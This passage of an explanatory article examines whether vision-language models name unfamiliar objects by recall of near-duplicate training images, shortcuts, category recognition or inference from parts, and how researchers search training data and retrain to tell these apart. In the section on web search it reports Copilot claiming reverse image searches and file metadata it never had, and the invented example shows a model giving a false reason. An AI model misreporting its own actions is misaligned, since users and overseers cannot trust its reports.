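# Reasoning or Recall When a Vision Model Names an Unfamiliar Object

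## How a model names an object, and four ways it can be right

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read scanned documents and identify things they do not recognise. When shown a picture of an old hand tool and asked "What is this?", a model will sometimes answer with a name that few people know.

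The name alone does not show how the model arrived at it. The model may have worked out what the tool is for from its visible parts, or it may have learned from many examples what that kind of tool looks like. Its training data, the images and texts it learned from, may also have included almost the same picture with the name beside it. A user with a single photograph may not mind which of these happened. But anyone who wants to predict how the model will do on the next unfamiliar object needs to know, because the possibilities lead to different results once the picture changes.

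### From pixels to a name

Most current models consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model, as *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models cheaper to run, sets out. The image encoder is a neural network that turns the picture into lists of numbers. The projector, which other authors call an adapter, converts those lists into the form in which the language model handles words. The language model then processes the converted image together with the user's question and generates the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

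$$p(\text{answer}) = \prod_j p(\text{token}_j \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, \text{earlier tokens})$$

The order of the name and the reason matters to anyone who reads a model's explanations, because a model that gives the name first generates the reason with the name already among its inputs.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the image size and token counts for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Its encoder takes a picture of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, in 64 rows of 64. The model pools these into 256 image tokens and places them in the same sequence as the text. Each image token stands for sixteen patches on average, so a small detail such as a hinge may occupy only a few tokens. The limit is adjustable in the next generation, for which the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists maximums from 70 to 1,120 tokens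 per image.

Some models, such as Gemma 4 12B, have no separate encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compares Gemma 4 12B with related models that do have one. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that Gemma's early-to-middle layers behave like an encoder, and that its output depends strongly on the image positions through layer 22.

Researchers often condense an encoder's output into one list of numbers for the whole picture, called the image embedding. Similar pictures get similar embeddings, so a computer can compare two pictures by comparing their embeddings.

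A vision model can have an object's name available well before it writes anything, so it can reach a name without a written chain of deduction. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes two stages inside the image encoder: attributes become recognisable in the shallow to middle layers, and the specific category follows in the deeper ones. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) follows the image tokens through the language model with the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-choosing step to every earlier layer. Tokens from a picture of a plate yielded nothing meaningful in the early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. Tokens from a hat and a bowl yielded the object's name in the earliest layers. The order in which these words appear cannot show whether the model derived "plate" from "round".

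### What captioned images teach

Many image encoders learn from pictures that people have put on the web with captions. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, describe how it learns. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training takes a batch of *N* image-caption pairs at a time. For each image *x<sub>i</sub>* with caption *y<sub>i</sub>*, training lowers this quantity:

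$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x_i, y_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(x_i, y_j)/\tau)}$$

Here "sim" is the similarity between the embeddings of the image and the caption, and τ is a setting that controls how much differences in similarity matter. The quantity falls when the image lies close to its own caption and far from the other *N* − 1 captions. Any cue that helps pick out the right caption lowers it, including the outline of a tool and the grey museum backdrop against which curators photograph such tools.

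In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much naming an object depends on pairs of this kind. They trained the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B on its full set of image-text pairs, and again after removing the pairs for some everyday objects, including pizza, umbrellas and toothbrushes. The image encoder had already learned to classify pictures of these objects, and the language model knew the words for them. The model mentioned the object in 87.3% of test images when trained on the full set, but in only 21.5% when trained without those pairs, so recognising the object and knowing its word were usually not enough to name it. They point out that an adapter can work as a lookup table, which links each object's appearance to its word and doesn't generalise further.

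Their encoder was trained without captions, unlike CLIP, the usual encoder for this model, so the 21.5% does not apply directly to other models. Still, the result suggests that a model that names a rare tool has probably been trained on captioned pictures of it.

The model may have kept more from those pictures than a general idea of the tool. Wang and colleagues define memorisation as storing the details of single training examples rather than learning patterns shared by many. To measure it, they train a second model without a particular image-caption pair and compare how closely the two models match that image to its caption. A small difference means that the pair was easy to match. In their CLIP models, pairs with wrong or imprecise captions showed the most memorisation, followed by atypical images. A rare tool is an atypical subject, so its picture is a plausible candidate for memorisation.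 *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) also describes work in which CLIP models retained objects that were in a training image but not in its caption.

A near-duplicate is a training image that is almost identical to the test image or shows the same object, such as a cropped copy or a second photograph of the same museum piece. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which deals with text, counts near-duplicates as part of the training data because the model was trained on their content, apart from small variations. The same reasoning applies to pictures, so the content of a test photograph can be in the training data even when the exact file is not.

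### The glove stretcher

The rest of the discussion uses one invented example, and the answers in it do not come from any actual model.

A photograph shows a hand tool with two blunt, tapering blades. Its levers do not cross at the pivot, so squeezing the handles opens the blades. The model answers "glove stretcher" and explains that "the serrated edge grips the leather". The name is correct, but the tool has no serrated edge. The explanation is the model's stated reason, which may or may not describe what produced the answer.

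Museum records support this description of the tool. The Whyte Museum's *Glove Stretcher*, a sterling silver piece from 1850–1875, has two long solid blades that are flat on the inside and rounded on the outside, and squeezing the handles opens them. The National Gallery of Victoria's ivory *Glove stretchers* have "plain blades". According to the gallery, tight kid gloves could stiffen or wrinkle when washed, so the owner pushed the closed tips into each finger and squeezed the handles to restore its shape. The gallery describes a pointed end, while the Princeton Museum's *Wooden Glove Stretcher* has rounded ends, which are closer to those in the constructed photograph. A stretcher with ridged blades may exist, but the photograph does not show one.

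The way a glove stretcher moves implies that its levers do not cross. Collections WA's *Glove Stretcher* entry likens the tool to long-nosed pliers or scissors and notes that squeezing one end opens the other. In scissors, each arm crosses to the other side at the pivot, so squeezing the handles closes the blades. If each arm stays on its own side, the same squeeze opens them. A glove stretcher is easy to mistake at a glance for one of these more common tools, but its pivot distinguishes it. The pivot is a diagnostic part, meaning a visible part whose change would make the object a different kind of thing.

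### Four routes to the same answer

**Near-duplicate recall** means naming an object because the picture resembles one or a few particular training images whose name the model learned. If the constructed photograph came from a museum website, the model may have trained on that picture or on another view of the same piece. A photograph of a different stretcher, taken in someone's kitchen, would remove this support. A new background might also remove it, depending on whether the model matches the tool or the whole picture. Altering the pivot would change little, since nearly everything else would still match.

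A **shortcut** is a cue that goes with the right name but isn't part of what makes the object that kind of thing. For the glove stretcher, a pair of kid gloves beside it or a legible caption would be a shortcut. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on common objects by asking models whether a given object was in the picture. Llama-3.2, an open model from Meta, recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual settings such as a warehouse. It also reported hydrants seven times more often in street scenes without one than in random hydrant-free pictures. Newer models show the effect too. Qwen3.5's average recognition on a collection of everyday photographs fell from 96.9% to 86.4% without the cue. These figures are for strong shortcuts, because Hosseini and colleagues chose the most influential cue for each object. Their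 questions also supplied the object's name, whereas the model in the glove-stretcher case had to produce it unaided.

The false reports of hydrants suggest that, if gloves were the cue, the model should also call a pair of pliers a "glove stretcher" when the pliers are next to some gloves.

**Category recognition** means naming an object from a general pattern learned over many varied examples of its kind. People recognise chairs this way and rarely need to work anything out. The model should still give the same name in a new photograph with a new background, so long as the tool looks typical. Because the pattern comes from photographs, it may be narrower than the kind itself. A contributor to the iNaturalist forum thread *Did computer vision get worse lately?* wrote that the site's species-identification system, a different sort of program, learns to identify "iNaturalist photos of taxa".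 It is hard to predict how the pivot will affect category recognition. If the learned pattern is mostly the outline, two long blades with flared handles, the model will still name the tool when the levers are crossed, but it won't if the pattern includes the form of the pivot.

**Inference from parts** means working out what an object is from its visible parts and what they could do. For the glove stretcher, the reasoning would be roughly that the levers do not cross, so squeezing opens the blades; the blades are blunt and narrow, so they are meant to go inside something and widen it without cutting it; and a glove finger is the right size. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) tests language models on something close to the second step. They must choose a replacement for a missing tool, such as a hammer, and the wrong options include objects that merely go with it, such as a screwdriver.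 To succeed, a model has to break the candidates down into properties like flatness and hardness and work out which ones the job needs, because recalling what each object usually does is not enough.

Inference from parts gives the firmest prediction of the four routes about the pivot. If the levers crossed, a squeeze would press the blades together and the tool couldn't stretch anything, so the name should change, perhaps to "pliers" or "tongs". Only this route also requires the model to know already, from text or elsewhere, that glove stretchers exist.

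The table compares the predictions. Its last two columns require an edited image, which is a copy with only one chosen feature changed.

| Route | Photograph of a different glove stretcher | Same tool, new background | Pivot edited so that the levers cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate recall | Name usually fails, unless this picture has a near-duplicate too | Name may fail if the match rests on the whole picture | Name stays |
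| Shortcut | Name depends on whether the cue is there | Name fails if the background held the cue | Name stays |
| Category recognition | Name stays for typical examples | Name mostly stays | Name stays if the pattern is the outline, changes if it includes the pivot |
| Inference from parts | Name stays if the working parts are visible | Name stays | Name changes |

These are tendencies, and no single column separates all four routes. For example, a name that changes with the pivot is consistent with both category recognition and inference from parts.

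A single answer can also draw on more than one route. The hydrant figures suggest this, since the street scene added thirteen percentage points but the model still recognised most hydrants without it. Wang and colleagues found a mixture inside CLIP, where neurons in the early layers respond to groups of examples such as classes and neurons in the later layers memorise individual examples. In the glove-stretcher case, a learned outline might narrow the field to scissor-like hand tools, and a partly memorised museum photograph might then supply the name. It is therefore useful to ask how much each route contributed and whether the model would have produced the name without it.

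### Three meanings of "unfamiliar"

Which routes were available to the model depends on what its training data contained. The word "unfamiliar" is ambiguous here, because it can describe an object that people rarely encounter, one that is rare in the training data, or one that is absent from it.

Glove stretchers are unfamiliar to most people now that few stretch their gloves, but they are not rare online. Cooper Hewitt has a web page for its *Glove Stretcher (Scotland for export)*, a wooden one from about 1880–1900, with its name, measurements and a public-domain image. Several other museums have similar pages. A developer who gathers captioned images from the web could easily collect some of these, though their existence does not show that any particular developer did.

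In *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) attribute models' trouble with rare objects to the scarcity of examples, so by "rare" they mean rare in the training data. A few examples provide little basis for category recognition, but they may be enough for near-duplicate recall.

A model cannot recall an object that was absent from its training data, but an object can be absent in more than one way. In the experiment by Gideoni and colleagues, the image encoder had been trained on pictures of pizza and the language model on text containing the word, and only the pairs that joined them were missing. For a glove stretcher, one would have to check separately whether the training data included pictures of the tool, texts that describe it, and captioned pictures.

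What counts as unfamiliar also varies from model to model. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on the same 30,752 images of subjects ranging from recent things to fictional ones. A subject counted as recognised when the similarity between the image and its name passed a threshold set for each model. Recognition rates ran from 1.3% to 79.8%. The test supplies the name and measures only how well it fits the image, so it is weak evidence of whether a model could produce the name itself. But the results show that a list of "unfamiliar objects" made for one model may not suit another.

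### A right name and a good ground

People discussing such answers tend to confuse whether the name is right with whether the model based it on good grounds.

Even judging whether the name is right requires a standard. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025) tested thirteen open models, all now several generations old, by asking what was in a picture without offering any options. On everyday objects and places, one of them, Qwen2-VL 7B, scored 46.4% when the answer had to contain the expected label and 78.7% when a language model judged whether the answer fitted the label. Part of the difference came from synonyms and part from answers that were true but too general, such as "dog" for a pug. The name "glove stretcher" for the tool in the photograph calls for an explanation because it is specific. A true but general answer such as "hinged hand tool" would prove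 very little.

The same tests included a procedure that used no language model and only retrieved the caption closest to the picture from a database. On flowers, food and pets, its answers contained the expected label 32.4% of the time, more often than those of eleven of the thirteen models, so matching alone can produce a correct and fairly specific name.

Whether the model had good grounds for a name depends partly on what one wants from it. A match to a near-duplicate is sound evidence about that one picture, but it is a poor way to predict how the model will do on other glove stretchers. Gloves lying beside the tool are weak evidence even when they lead to the right name. Category recognition involves no deduction, but it can be an excellent ground if the learned pattern tracks the features that define the category. Good reasoning can also end in a wrong name. Some surgical dilators open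 when squeezed, as glove stretchers do, so a model could analyse a dilator's blades and pivot correctly and still call it a glove stretcher.

In the constructed case, the model names the object correctly but cites serrations that aren't there. It may have relied on the pivot and then given a different reason, so the missing serrations don't show that the name was a lucky guess.

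## Searching the training data for similar images

Near-duplicate recall depends on a particular picture having been in the training data, so anyone who has that data can search it for the picture. The data may contain hundreds of millions of images, so the search usually starts with comparisons that need little computation and find copies, then moves to ones that need more and find looser resemblances.

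### From copies to near-duplicates

An exact hash is a short code that a program computes from the bytes of a file. Identical files have identical codes, so the program can find them by comparing codes instead of pictures. But if someone resaves a museum's photograph of a glove stretcher at lower quality, the bytes change and the codes no longer match.

A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. In a common version, the program shrinks the picture, turns it grey, breaks it down into wave-like patterns of light and dark, and keeps only the coarsest patterns. It writes a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for each that is weaker. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions at which their codes differ. Resized or recompressed copies usually differ from the original in only a few positions. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the developers'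 check of their own data with 64-bit perceptual hashes, and lists 3,459 samples in one open training collection that duplicate material from MMBench, a widely used test of vision-language models.

The hash keeps only a picture's coarse pattern, so mirroring or cropping the picture can change the hash a great deal. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) found that the hashes of altered copies could differ in as many positions as those of unrelated pictures, so no cut-off reliably separated the two. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, also concludes that perceptual hashing would substantially undercount the duplicates. Perceptual hashing would probably miss a second photograph of the same glove stretcher taken from another angle.

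Image embeddings cope better with such changes. The usual way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score for a test image *x* is its highest cosine similarity to any image *z* in the training data *D*, where *e* stands for the embedding:

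$$s(x)=\max_{z\in D}\cos\big(e(x),e(z)\big)$$

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the test photograph has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the only two training images have embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The first training image gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the second gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. So *s(x)* is 0.96, and the first image is the nearest neighbour.

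Aubin and colleagues ran the whole sequence on their own image collection. They removed about 21.6 million duplicates by matching web addresses and perceptual hashes. They then computed embeddings with SSCD, a copy-detection network, and retrieved the 64 nearest neighbours of each remaining image. They treated pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.75 as near-duplicates, which removed another 5.2 million images. In the samples they inspected by eye, pairs above 0.75 were crops, mirror images, recoloured versions and similar variants, while pairs below it were related but visibly different, such as separate frames from one series.

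That cut-off works for removing redundant files, but it is too strict for the glove stretcher. A photograph of the same museum piece from another angle could score below 0.75 and still be the one from which the model learned the name. The method in the audit of scanned documents fits this case better. It uses embeddings to find candidate pairs, then compares small visual details and any legible text in a slower second step. The engraving or hallmark on a silver glove stretcher could show whether two photographs are of the same piece.

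Overlap with the training data varies so much between test sets that it has to be measured for each one. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), a paper on Vietnamese image search, reports that 401 of the 558 test images in one captioning set were near-duplicates of training images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They found near-duplicates for 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches of common things, and for none of the 18,574 photographs in ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles.

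### A baseline that only copies

The nearest-neighbour baseline is a program that finds the training image most similar to the test image and answers with that image's caption. It cannot reason, so its score on a test estimates how well a model could do by copying alone.

Researchers developed this method when image captioning was new. *Language Models for Image Captioning* (2015) first reproduced the simple version, which copies a caption from the closest image. It then tried a version that gathers the captions of the 90 closest images and chooses the one whose wording overlaps most with the others. The second version is less likely to repeat a detail that was true of only one picture. According to *Generating Natural Questions About an Image* (2016), such baselines outscored caption-writing models on automatic measures, and up to 80% of the captions from one nearly state-of-the-art model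 were identical to captions in its training set. In comparisons reported in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (2015), people still preferred newly written captions to copied ones.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of near-duplicate recall than it seems, because the captions described everyday scenes. A sentence about a man on a surfboard fits hundreds of pictures, so a model can produce it word for word after learning a general pattern. "Glove stretcher" fits far fewer pictures, so a baseline that gives this name has probably found a picture of one.

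In the constructed case, the tester would look up the photograph's nearest neighbours in the training data and read their captions. If the closest image is a museum picture captioned "Glove stretcher, ivory", copying that caption would have been enough, so the model's correct answer is no evidence of anything more. If the closest images are scissors and curling tongs, captioned as such, the model did something that the baseline could not. It might have inferred the answer from the object's parts, but it might equally have recognised the category from stretchers that look less like this one.

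### Plotting accuracy against similarity

Each photograph has one value of *s(x)*. A researcher can sort a few thousand test images by this value, divide them into narrow bands and plot the model's accuracy in each band.

If a model named objects only by recalling near-duplicate training images, its accuracy would stay near chance at low and moderate similarities and climb steeply as *s(x)* approached 1. A model that generalised well, whether by recognising the category or by inferring from parts, would already be accurate at low similarities, and its accuracy would change little as *s(x)* increased.

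Mayilvahanan and colleagues drew this plot for a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, and the result fits neither extreme. The model correctly classified 35% of sketches whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of only 0.38. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so 35% is far too high to come from recalling near-duplicates alone. Accuracy reached up to 69% for sketches with a near-copy in the training data, but the model still misnamed nearly a third of them.

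The plot doesn't justify attributing the whole 34-point rise to recall. A sketch with a close match on the web is likely to be a typical drawing of a popular subject, and typical drawings are also easier to recognize by category. Backgrounds and drawing styles affect the embedding too, so a shortcut based on them could produce part of the slope. Separating these explanations requires retraining the model without the similar images.

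### Counting how often a kind appears

A researcher can instead count how many training images show the same kind of object. This measure is coarser than a search for similar pictures, because a count of 200 glove stretchers could include the test photograph itself or consist entirely of pictures that look nothing like it.

In the best-known study of this sort, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 standard tests. For each concept, they searched the captions of several training collections for its words, ran an image-tagging program over the pictures, and counted the pairs in which both the caption and the picture matched. The tagger is needed because the caption search looks for the words of a name separately. Without it, "Paramedic with gloves and a stretcher" would count as a mention of "glove stretcher".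 But this means the count for a rare tool depends on whether the tagger can recognise the tool, which is the ability in question.

They found that accuracy rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the count *f*:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Each tenfold increase in examples adds about the same number of percentage points, *b*. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures added ten points, adding another ten would take 10,000 pictures in total. The trend persisted in a model trained without the images most similar to the test images, so near-duplicates alone do not explain it. Udandarao and colleagues also built a test, "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the least frequent concepts, such as the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 common classes, although the gap was smaller for the more capable models.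 All these classification results come from models that choose from a list of names, and the results predate the current generation of vision-language models.

In *UOUO*, Pi, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied objects much closer to the glove stretcher. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, to list tools that matter to specialists in each branch of manufacturing but that few other people know. They collected pictures through Google's image search and removed the backgrounds, so that a model could not identify a bulldozer from the building site around it. Each question showed four objects and asked where the named one was. GPT-4o chose the right position 88% of the time when the other three objects were random and 68% when they looked similar. The much smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 70% and 42%, while guessing would score 25%. Removing the background is a good control for one kind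 of shortcut, but the test shows little about recall because its pictures were already on the web and the question supplied the name.

Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 questions in nine categories for *WorldVQA*. Each question requires the model to come up with the specific name of something in a picture, and true but general answers count as wrong. To measure stored visual knowledge, they excluded images with visible text and questions that need several steps of reasoning. They also compared every image with LAION and Common Crawl, two large bodies of web data, and replaced any that had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more on a copy-detection embedding with screenshots from videos.

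The table shows some of the results. The F-score combines the share of all questions that a model answered correctly with the share of its attempted answers that were correct.

| Model | Accuracy overall (%) | F-score, objects and products | F-score, culture, arts and crafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4 | 48.1 | 47.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3 | 44.7 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 39.6 | 32.6 |
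| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8 | 39.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| Kimi-VL-16B-A3B | 12.0 | 10.8 | 10.1 |

These scores are for models available at the start of 2026, and newer ones may do better. The scores are low partly because Zhou and colleagues dropped every question that all five of their trial models answered correctly and removed some of the other easy ones, so 47% is not the share of ordinary things that Gemini 3 Pro can name. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, developed the test and used Gemini 3 Pro to help vet the questions. Either fact could have biased the ranking slightly.

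To see whether rarity explained the errors, Zhou and colleagues looked up how frequent each name was in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, an open project that gathers training data for CLIP-like models. The questions that most trial models answered correctly clustered among the most frequent names, and harder questions tended to involve rarer ones. This matches the trend that Udandarao and colleagues found, here in models that write their answers freely. The correlation doesn't establish that rarity caused the errors, because rare things may also be harder to tell from their close relatives, and human reviewers can only partly rule that out.

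The checks do not ensure, although Zhou and colleagues claim they do, that a correct answer reflects genuine knowledge rather than retrieval from the training history. They cover two public sources, and the tested models may have trained on others. A cut-off of 0.95 may also let through a different photograph of the same object. The model's own confidence doesn't help to sort the answers either, because Gemini 3 Pro reported confidence of 95% or higher in more than 85% of cases, whether or not it was right.

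### Why a match does not settle the question

Even when researchers can search all the training data, finding a similar image shows only that recall was possible. The model may have learned nothing from that image, or the caption may not have named the object. Udandarao and colleagues found that the caption and picture had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of the pairs in the collections they examined.

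The choice of embedding also affects the result. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) searched 1.85 million figures from medical papers for images resembling those in SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans. One embedding flagged 19.8% of the test images as having an extremely close neighbour, while another from the same family, with a threshold set in the same way, flagged 4.2%. They inspected the 20 images flagged under the strict criterion and found that each image and its neighbour showed the same kind of scan from the same angle but of different patients, with at most one doubtful case. Any effect of these neighbours on the models' probability of giving the correct answer was too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between models.

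Museum photographs of hinged tools on grey backdrops probably look much alike, as chest X-rays do. A high similarity score for the constructed photograph might therefore come from a match with another maker's glove stretcher, or with a pair of glove-box tongs in the same pose. An image of the glove stretcher could have helped the model recognize the category, but an image of the tongs would not have helped it name the object.

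Mayilvahanan and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they compared two CLIP embeddings. The two ranked test images by similarity in much the same order, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93. The two findings are compatible, because embeddings can rank images similarly and still place very different numbers of them above a fixed threshold, so a threshold from one study can't simply be reused in another. Xu and colleagues set theirs by measuring how close each of 5,000 medical figures was to its nearest neighbour and taking the closest 1% as the cutoff. They then checked it on 2,000 paintings, and none crossed it.

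### When the training images are secret

Developers of leading models do not publish their training images, so an outsider cannot compute *s(x)* for those models. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) instead looks for signs of leaked test questions in a model's behaviour. Testers who still want to search for similar images have three partial substitutes.

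One option is to study a model whose training data is open. *FineVision* (2025) introduced an open training collection for vision-language models, searched it for images similar to those in 66 public tests, and released both the software and the embeddings of the test images. Anyone who trains a model on this collection can search it for images similar to a given photograph. If the model starts from a ready-made image encoder, however, the search has to include the encoder's training images as well. Findings from an open model also may not carry over to a closed one. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in four open collections were strongly correlated, at 0.63 to 0.97, so an object that is rare in one is probably rare in others drawn from the web. This correlation can help estimate how rare glove stretchers are in a closed collection, but not whether the collection includes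 a particular photograph.

Reverse image search is quicker. Services such as TinEye and Google's image search turn a picture into a digital fingerprint and look for matches in their databases. If the glove-stretcher photograph appears on a museum's website beside the object's name, a developer could have collected both, if the page existed before the model's training data was gathered. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the service may not have indexed the page and the developer may have used images that were never on the open web.

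The most useful substitute for a search is an unpublished photograph. For example, a tester could borrow a glove stretcher, photograph it and keep the file offline until the test. The training data then can't contain that picture, but it may contain other photographs of the same stretcher or, if it was made in a factory, a catalogue photograph of an identical one. A stretcher carved at home would be safer, and a newly made object safer still. The video screenshots in *WorldVQA* only partly solve the problem, since the videos may themselves be in a training set.

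### Switching off web search

An unpublished photograph is a much less useful test if the model can search the web while it answers, as many chatbots can. The model could then find the object's name on a museum's page instead of recalling it from training or inferring it from the picture.

*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (CJR, 2025) reports a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten press photographs and asked for the place, date and source of each. Only 14 of 280 answers had the location, date and photographer all correct. Most of the chatbots described the picture in words, searched the web for those words and then refined the search. In one success, Perplexity used a Spanish-looking number plate, the style of the buildings and brown floodwater to identify the floods in Valencia and find the right photographer. GPT-5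 sometimes appeared to run a reverse image search, because it returned the addresses of pages that contained the exact picture.

Search should still be turned off when testing object names, despite the low success rate. A verbal description is a poor way to find one press photograph, since many pictures fit the same words, but it may be enough to find a kind of tool. A search for "antique hinged tool, blunt blades, opens when squeezed" only has to lead to a page about any glove stretcher, not the particular one pictured.

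The tester should turn off search in the settings or use a version of the model without tools, give the file a neutral name, and remove any embedded description. Asking the model whether it searched is not enough. In the Tow Center's test, Copilot's output included claims that it had run reverse image searches on three services and read data embedded in the file, but the file contained no such data. A log from the software that runs the model is better evidence because it records each search request independently of the model's output.

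## Removing similar images and retraining

Finding a similar image in the training data doesn't show whether the model needed it. To test this, a researcher can remove the image, train a new model on the remaining data and show both models the same test photograph. If the new model still answers "glove stretcher", the original would probably have been right without the image. If the new model fails, the image or its caption probably contributed to the original answer.

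Training involves chance, such as random starting values, so two models trained on identical data disagree about some pictures. The researcher therefore has to train several models with the similar images and several without them. Removing many images can also lower accuracy simply by shrinking the training set, so the researcher should train other models with the same number of images removed at random.

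### The influence of one training image

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, expressed this comparison as a score. The influence of training image *i* on test image *j* is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,j)=P(\text{correct on } j \mid \text{trained with } i)-P(\text{correct on } j \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

A score of 1 means that models are always right about *j* when they have trained on *i* and always wrong otherwise. A score of 0 means that training on *i* makes no difference to how often they are right about *j*.

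Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 images, because each image would need its own group of retrained models. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images. Each image was in the training data for about 1,400 models and left out for about 600, so they could use the same 2,000 models to score every pair of images.

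Suppose someone did this with a collection that contains a museum photograph of an ivory glove stretcher. Of the 1,400 models trained on the photograph, 1,120 (80%) correctly name the stretcher in the test picture. Of the 600 trained without it, 180 (30%) do. The photograph's influence is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Training on it clearly helped, but it cannot be the only source of the name, because some models trained without it also answered correctly. By Feldman and Zhang's formula for the error, an estimate from 2,000 models is typically off by no more than about 0.05. A score of 0.03 could therefore be due to chance, but 0.5 is far too large for that.

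They then looked for pairs in which a training image had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image with the same label. They also required the models to have memorised the training image, meaning that training on it raised their chance of labelling it correctly by at least 25 percentage points. ImageNet yielded 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the total. Of those test images, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image.

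Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. More than 80% of the pairs scored lower, and the pictures in them looked very similar but mostly came from different sets. In the glove-stretcher case, a score of 0.5 would suggest two photographs of the same stretcher, and 0.2 might mean another stretcher in a similar pose. Either would count as near-duplicate recall if the model's answer depended on that one picture.

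To check the scores, Feldman and Zhang removed all the high-influence training images at once from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and trained 100 new models. Accuracy on the test images that the removed images had influenced fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the overall loss came from the influenced test images, so the removed images had helped almost only with their close matches.

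Feldman and Zhang attribute this to the many rare and atypical examples in natural image collections. If only one training picture shows a certain kind of thing, a model can't learn a general pattern for it, and memorising that picture gives it the best chance of classifying the next one correctly. Training also can't distinguish a useful rare example from a mislabelled one, so the model memorises both.

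Feldman and Zhang studied image classifiers, which pick a label from a fixed list, but one of their results is also relevant to testing vision-language models. To reduce computation, they trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100 and then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. This method found 38 memorised training images, whereas retraining the whole network found 18,099, because most of the memorisation had taken place in the earlier layers. If a researcher removes the museum photograph from a vision-language model's later training data but keeps a pretrained image encoder, the encoder may still retain what it learned from that photograph.

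### Removing every image that is closer than ImageNet's

Influence scores identify which test images depend on particular training images, but not how much of a large model's accuracy comes from similar images in general. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that CLIP's accuracy on sketches rose with the sketches' similarity to the training data. To test how much of that accuracy came from similar images, they removed millions of the most similar ones from the training data and retrained CLIP.

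The researchers based their rule for what counts as too similar on ImageNet's training set of about 1.3 million images. Models trained on ImageNet alone do much worse than CLIP on sketches. If CLIP's advantage comes from having closer matches in its training data, that advantage should mostly disappear once those matches are removed.

For each test image, they computed a score *s(x)*, the image's cosine similarity to the closest training image. They call the full list of these scores for a test set the similarity gap.

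Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from a version of LAION without duplicates, about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training images with simple captions. They then removed every LAION image that was closer to a test image than that test image's nearest neighbour in ImageNet. For example, if a sketch of a banjo had a similarity of 0.60 to the closest ImageNet image, they removed any LAION image with a similarity of 0.61 to the sketch but could keep one at 0.59. After the pruning, each test image was exactly as far from its nearest neighbour in the large training set as from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet.

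They repeated this for six test sets and trained a CLIP model on each pruned collection. The table compares each model's accuracy on the corresponding test set with the accuracy of a model trained on the unpruned collection.

| Test set | What it contains | Images removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 8.34 million | 50.2 | 44.8 |
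| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 5.74 million | 72.9 | 69.5 |
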